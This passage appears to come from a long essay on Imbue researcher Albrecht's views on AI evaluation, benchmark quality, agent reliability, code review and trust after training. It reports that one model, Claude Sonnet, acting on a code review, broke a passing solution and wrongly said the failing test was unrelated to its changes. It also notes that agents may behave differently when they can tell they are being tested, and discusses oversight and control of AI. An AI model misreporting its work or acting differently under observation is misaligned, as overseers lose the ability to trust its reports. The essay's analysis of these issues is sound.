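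Imbue instead gave every model the same multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the letter of the right answer. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, and for a single question it is simply 1 divided by the probability. Suppose a question has four options, and the model divides the remaining probability evenly among the three wrong ones:

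| Probability of the right answer | Log loss | Perplexity | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 | Wrong |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 5 | Wrong |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 2.5 | Right |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.25 | Right |

The log loss falls by 0.69 at every step. Accuracy changes only between the second row and the third, so it does not reflect the other two improvements.

Models fresh from training rarely answer with a letter, and when Imbue forced small ones to choose, they nearly always picked A. The team therefore fine-tuned every model on similar questions before testing it, which taught the models more than the answer format. On RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark, accuracy was 56% after fine-tuning on trivial questions, 70% after fine-tuning on all the other benchmarks, and 85% when the fine-tuning included RACE's own practice questions. The metric therefore measures what a model can do after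 practice on very similar questions, which makes it useful for comparing training runs but less useful for predicting how the model would handle an unfamiliar task.

### Are sudden abilities an illusion?

Albrecht told Practical AI that the idea for the metric came from the 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Its lead author, Rylan Schaeffer, later appeared on Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024). Researchers had reported that abilities such as arithmetic appeared abruptly once models reached a certain size. Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author, explains in TWIML AI's *Are Emergent Behaviors in LLMs an Illusion?* (2024) that a nonlinear metric can make steady progress look sudden. For example, if a model must get all five digits of a sum right, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%, its accuracy on the whole sum rises from 3% to 33%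 and then 77%.

Albrecht found the argument "relatively compelling" and said that on a log scale Imbue's own results improved in a "nice straight line". Frankle agreed, but added that with a log scale "anything can look however you want it to look".

Imbue's own tests also showed that a smooth metric did not guarantee smooth improvement. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 70B had a worse log loss on the multiple-choice questions than the 7-billion-parameter version. Du, Zeng and colleagues later found, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their training loss fell below a threshold, even when the metric was continuous. The choice of metric therefore explains only some of the jumps. Even when the probability of success rises smoothly, a user may notice the ability only once the model succeeds most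 of the time.

### Cleaning the benchmarks

Even a precise metric is of little use if the questions are bad. For one garbled question in RACE, the official answer was "Koala Conservation Center". Llama 2 70B chose it and was marked correct. Imbue's model and four others chose "Australian Eastern coastline", but the passage didn't help decide between the two answers. *Sanitized open-source datasets for natural language and code understanding* describes how Imbue tried to remove such questions from 11 public benchmarks.

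Ten people judged each of about 3,000 questions. Each person answered the question, rated their confidence, and scored 13 possible problems, such as bad grammar or more than one correct answer. At 15 judgments per person per question, that made about 450,000 in all. Imbue combined confidence, agreement and reported problems into a quality score, and used part of the data to train a language model to predict that score. The team then removed the questions with the lowest predicted quality, about 4% of the public test questions, and corrected 179 wrong answers in the public answer keys.

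Imbue had people write new questions in the style of each benchmark to guard against contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Most results were similar on the old and new versions. On the two main exceptions, the new questions differed in kind from the old ones, so those results are weak evidence about contamination. Imbue then published the new questions, so later models may have trained on them. Scale Labs was more careful with GSM1k, its new version of a popular mathematics benchmark, and released only 50 of the 1,000 problems.

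On several of the benchmarks, all six models scored almost perfectly on the clear questions. Albrecht concluded that the remaining differences in scores on such tests mostly reflect how well a model guesses the answer to "questions that make no sense".

This is too sweeping. The closed models, which Imbue had not fine-tuned, did poorly on mathematics when they had to answer without working through the problem, and got only 70 to 75% on Imbue's new questions about code. The cleaning method also has weaknesses. The model that predicted quality was only 61% accurate at sorting questions into the better and worse halves. People are less confident and agree less on hard questions, so the quality score may be lower for good questions that are hard. The team looked for wrong answer keys only among questions that most models had missed. It would not have found wrong keys that the models matched,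 so its corrections tended to raise scores.

### Working with flawed tests

Frankle thinks researchers have to accept flawed tests. He told Latent Space that evaluation is the hardest part of the work and that no benchmark is good. Yet he said benchmarks have given the field "useful hills to climb", and models have improved. When he hires researchers, he looks above all for people who can tolerate some mess. He still welcomed Imbue's work cleaning up benchmarks, because a team may think it has room to improve on a benchmark when it has none. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 95%, and one that scores 97% has learned some of the mistakes.

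Albrecht agreed that progress doesn't require perfect evaluations, and said his team's more interesting tests were the messy internal ones it could not publish. But he puts more weight than Frankle does on examining individual questions. On Practical AI, he advised anyone building a real system to write at least 100 test cases by hand, check that people agree on the answers, and then check that real users ask for the same kind of thing.

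## From understanding to reliable and safe agents

A hundred hand-written test cases can show that an agent usually works, but in 2024 Albrecht thought that making it reliable was the hard part. He told Practical AI that his team had interviewed many founders of agent companies, who could quickly build a first version that was right 60 or 70% of the time. Customers needed much higher accuracy, and getting from 80% to 90, 95, 99 and finally 99.99% was "actually a lot of work". The successful agents mostly had narrow jobs, where a designer could anticipate what might go wrong.

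### How small errors add up

An agent takes many steps, and one mistake can ruin the whole task. On the Cognitive Revolution, Albrecht gave the example of ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all ten steps succeed is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. Higher success rates give these results:

| Success at each step | All 10 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
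|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step fails nearly two out of three 100-step tasks. To finish 99% of them, it has to cut its error rate per step by a factor of about 100, from 1% to 0.01%.

Agents are much more reliable when they can correct their mistakes. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, only about 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. A model that made a tenth as many mistakes would do as well without checking its work. Albrecht's example of a reliable agent was a dog, which crosses roads for years without getting hit because it is cautious. He said the agents of 2024 lacked that kind of common sense.

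### What a model has really learned

Albrecht thinks understanding a model helps because it shows where the model will fail before a customer finds out. His clearest example, from the Cognitive Revolution interview, is addition. He said that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn at best modular addition, which works like a clock. On a dial with the numbers 0 to 9 spaced 36 degrees apart, the network adds 7 and 5 by turning 252 degrees and then another 180. That is one full turn plus 72 degrees, so it lands on 2. This is correct on a ten-number dial, but the dial has no place for 12, and the method does not extend to longer numbers.

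Children learn at school to add column by column and carry, a method that works for numbers of any length. Albrecht described research by a friend who put markers in front of the digits. 47 + 35 might become a4 b7 + a3 b5, so that the network can match digits by letter. With the markers, the network learned a simpler procedure that did work on longer sums. Knowing what the network had originally learned pointed to this change in the data.

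Albrecht thought most tasks were probably like this, but that was a guess. The evidence came from small networks trained on one kind of problem, where researchers can work out the procedure. His claim about transformers was also too broad, since the network with the markers was itself a transformer. He also mentioned an easier remedy, having the system call a calculator. An engineer who only needs correct sums can do that without knowing how the network adds.

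In his other example, Albrecht showed a language model a line of code with a bug and asked whether the line had a bug. The model answered yes, but it also answered yes for a line that was definitely correct. In a 20-line function with one faulty line, a model that always answers yes would catch the bug and raise 19 false alarms. Albrecht discovered the problem by including a case where the right answer was no, which any careful experimenter could have done without a theory or a look inside the network.

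In 2022 he, Ellie Kitanidis and Abe Fetterman had already written about a similar problem in *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics and safety*. They tested language models on part of ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios that people have labeled as morally acceptable or not. With a new way of prompting, one model scored higher than people did. But it made different mistakes than people do, and small changes to a scenario could flip its answer. When the researchers asked for reasons, models often defended unethical acts. The models are now out of date, so the paper is not evidence about current ones, but it still shows why a high average score is a poor guide to how a system will handle a case worded differently.

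Albrecht was open to using language models in public decisions. On the Cognitive Revolution, he described how Imbue had used them to analyze thousands of public comments sent to a US government agency about AI policy. To see whether the model was often wrong or biased, the team compared its answers on a smaller sample with people's answers to the same questions. The model was still a black box, but the team had measured how far they could rely on its answers.

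### Judging an agent's work

Albrecht's advice to write at least 100 test cases by hand helps more early in an agent's development than near the end, when failures are rare. An agent that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 cases in a row. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.01% with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 passes in a row. Writing the cases is still useful because it makes the team decide what counts as a right answer. Beyond the test cases, Albrecht wanted people to audit samples of the agent's real work and watch for changes in what users asked.

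Deciding what counts as right is often the hard part. Albrecht told Practical AI that when systems failed in Imbue's evaluations, the usual cause was an incomplete request: "I didn't really decide what I wanted." Two programmers may want slightly different versions of the same function, and one programmer may change his mind after seeing the result. Albrecht therefore wanted a coding agent to list its assumptions, state how confident it was in each, and let the user change them.

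He went further on Latent Space, saying he would prefer an agent that was right about 10% less often if it always told him when it was unsure. Suppose one agent gets 90 of 100 tasks right and gives no warnings, while another gets 80 right and flags all 20 failures. The user has to review all 100 of the first agent's results to find the 10 bad ones, but only the 20 flagged results from the second. This advantage depends on how accurate the warnings are. The model that reported a bug on every line would flag all 100 results, so the user would still have to review them all.

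Automatic tests have a similar weakness. Albrecht looked at two runs that the AgentBench paper presented as successes and thought neither agent had found the right solution. One agent converted text to ASCII, a character set that has no é, so the program could not handle a name like José. The patch passed because the tests did not cover such cases. He said this is hard to avoid in realistic coding tasks, since nobody can write tests for every possible way of fixing a bug.

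SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of real bugs from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Scores on such a benchmark can therefore be too low when narrow tests reject good patches, as well as too high when weak tests accept bad ones.

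### Puzzles as a testing ground

Albrecht was also wary of tests that had little to do with real work. In ARC-AGI, a test created by the researcher François Chollet, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In 2024 Albrecht said a team could spend a long time getting good at such puzzles without making more general progress. He considered them a "toy", useful for learning about a model but not something to optimize for.

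In February 2026 his company, Imbue, published *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution*. The method treats each puzzle as a programming task. It starts with a program that returns the grid unchanged. A language model then rewrites the program, guided by a picture of the cells the program got wrong. Better versions are more likely to be rewritten again, and the process continues for up to 16 rounds.

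A program can fit every example in a puzzle and still fail the test. In one puzzle, the dividing line is red in every example but yellow or green in the test grids, so a program that looks for red fails. A program's score therefore combines correctness on the examples (90%), a model's judgment of how well the program carries over to the test grids (7%), and the simplicity of the code (3%).

| Model | Score alone | Score with evolution | Cost per puzzle |
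|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 |

These scores are on the public puzzles because the organizers had paused evaluation of new community entries on the semi-private set. Imbue compared the method with each model's ordinary score but did not report what the same model would achieve with an equal budget for separate attempts, so some of the gain may come from trying more often. That baseline needed more work by the standard Albrecht applied to training data.

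The post does not quite contradict what he said in 2024. Imbue had built the tool to improve the prompts and decision rules in Vet, its checker for coding agents, and the tool's results on the puzzles showed that it worked elsewhere too. Yet parts of the method, such as highlighting the cells that change, suit only grids. The post also gives no figures for how much evolution improved Vet, which would have been more relevant to programmers than the puzzle results.

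### Checking code that agents write

Albrecht explained his approach to everyday code at the AI Engineer World's Fair, in *Beyond the Prototype* (2025). When an agent reports that it has added 59 lines, the developer can either read them all or merge them and hope they work. Albrecht wanted another AI system to check the code for faults as soon as the agent had written it, when faults are easiest to fix.

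Before any of this, the agent should find out how others have solved the problem and then write a plan. In his demonstration, the agent had standing instructions not to write code until the plan was ready. Written specifications matter because an agent may not have access to the emails and chats in which people made their decisions. A strict style guide can rule out whole classes of error. For example, Imbue's guide favors data that a program cannot change after creating it, which prevents two processes from altering the same thing at once.

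To catch the remaining faults, he recommended three kinds of check:

- Linters, which are programs that flag suspicious code. Sculptor, Imbue's workspace for coding agents, compared the warnings before and after an agent's work, so that the agent at least added no new ones to a messy project.
- Tests, including some that follow a user's actions, such as putting an item in a shopping cart. A language model can also generate thousands of unusual inputs and point out results that look odd.
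- Review by a language model, which can look for missing requirements or conflicts with the project's design.

He also suggested that developers whose code is correct ask an agent to write many tests, then discard the ones that fail. The remaining tests protect the program from unwanted changes later. But if the code was wrong, the discarded tests may be the ones that found the bug.

Albrecht spent little time on repairs because he thought agents fixed problems more easily than people expect. He quoted the saying that "a problem well stated is half solved" and suggested trying a hundred times with different agents if necessary. He gave no success rate for this.

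His company, Imbue, later published evidence that repairs can go wrong. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) used Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another set of realistic coding problems. One agent wrote a solution, a second reviewed it, and a third acted on the review without seeing the benchmark's tests. The average score did not change significantly, and the score stayed the same in more than 70% of trials. In some of these trials, the third agent still improved the code in ways the tests did not measure, such as by removing repeated work.

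The team then took 15 solutions that had already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues in eight of them. Six of the comments asked for more tests, and two pointed to real or potential errors. After the repairs, one of the 15 solutions no longer passed. The sample is too small to estimate how often repairs do harm, but the individual failures show how it happens. In one, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colors, and the reviewer asked only for tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added them but also rewrote the rounding. When an existing test failed, Sonnet reported that the failure had nothing to do with its changes.

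More detailed reviews made Sonnet's repairs riskier. On one task, given short comments, it changed four lines and still passed 16 of 17 tests. Given the full comments, it changed 113 lines across eight files and passed only 8. Across 64 trials, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines after a full review and 19 after a summary, while Opus changed 11 and 9. So describing the problem better did not always lead to a better repair, at least with Sonnet, the weaker model.

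Allowing Sonnet to skip an issue when unsure reduced its excess changes and, Imbue reports, eliminated the worst failures. This fits Albrecht's preference for agents that express uncertainty. It also shows that a review process needs testing as a whole, since the code can get worse even when the reviewer is right.

### Trust after training

All these checks take place after training. When Albrecht was asked on Practical AI how to build trust into training itself, he said this was worth doing but that "by far the largest place" to focus was afterwards. He said people decide whether to give someone their credit card by watching what that person does, not because of the person's schooling. He wanted a system with no connection to the original model to predict whether an agent's next action might be dangerous or unwelcome.

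At other times he has put understanding first. In the 2021 interview, he hoped for "intelligence that we actually understand". In Imbue's April 2026 episode, he said it was hard to make well-grounded claims about safety without understanding the system. He said that someone who sees a bridge only as a black box can claim at best that "it didn't fall down yet".

The two positions are compatible if people need understanding to judge how far they can rely on the checks. Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 jobs without a disaster. By the same arithmetic as before, its disaster rate is probably below 0.03%, but only if its future jobs resemble the past ones. New tools or a different kind of customer may make the record irrelevant. Albrecht allowed for this in 2024, when he said users had to know what data a model had learned from and whether its tasks had since changed.

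A separate checker does not remove the problem if it is also a language model. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its actions and the checker misses one mistake in ten, only 0.1% of actions go wrong unnoticed. That calculation assumes the two systems fail independently. If both misread the same ambiguous request, the checker may miss every resulting mistake.

Some safeguards depend much less on understanding. In his 2025 talk, Albrecht warned against running tests with access to a live Gmail account, where one mistake could delete all of someone's mail. An agent without access to the account cannot do that, however its network works. In 2026 Imbue introduced fine-grained permissions for the web requests agents make. Such limits support a narrow but solid safety claim, though they become less useful as people give agents more access to do more work.

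People can also trust some things without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain it, because long use had shown what it did. But aspirin does not act differently in a trial, while an agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Albrecht's bridge comparison is therefore too strong for simple restrictions on an agent, but reasonable for broad claims about how a capable agent will act in new situations. Daniel Kunin added in the same conversation that AI engineers design the training process that produces a model, whereas civil engineers design the bridge itself, so a fault in a model is harder to trace back to a decision.

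### Who has to understand

On the podcast, Jamie Simon returned to the objection that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. His reply was mainly about safety, which he described as the one area where people should not hand over control completely, "unless you trust the AIs to police themselves". He said a basic theory would give people "a foot in the door". Albrecht agreed, saying that control and oversight seemed hard to achieve without such a theory.

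This is a good reason for people to be able to check an explanation, but they may not have to discover it themselves. If an AI system proposed a law of training, researchers could test the law's predictions on new networks, as they did with µP. During the conversation, Kanjun Qiu suggested using AI this way, and three months later Imbue (2026) announced Catalyst, a research tool whose listed uses include discovering explanations. The harder case is an explanation that predicts well but no person can follow. People could confirm only that it had worked so far, which would leave them roughly where Albrecht's bridge inspector started.
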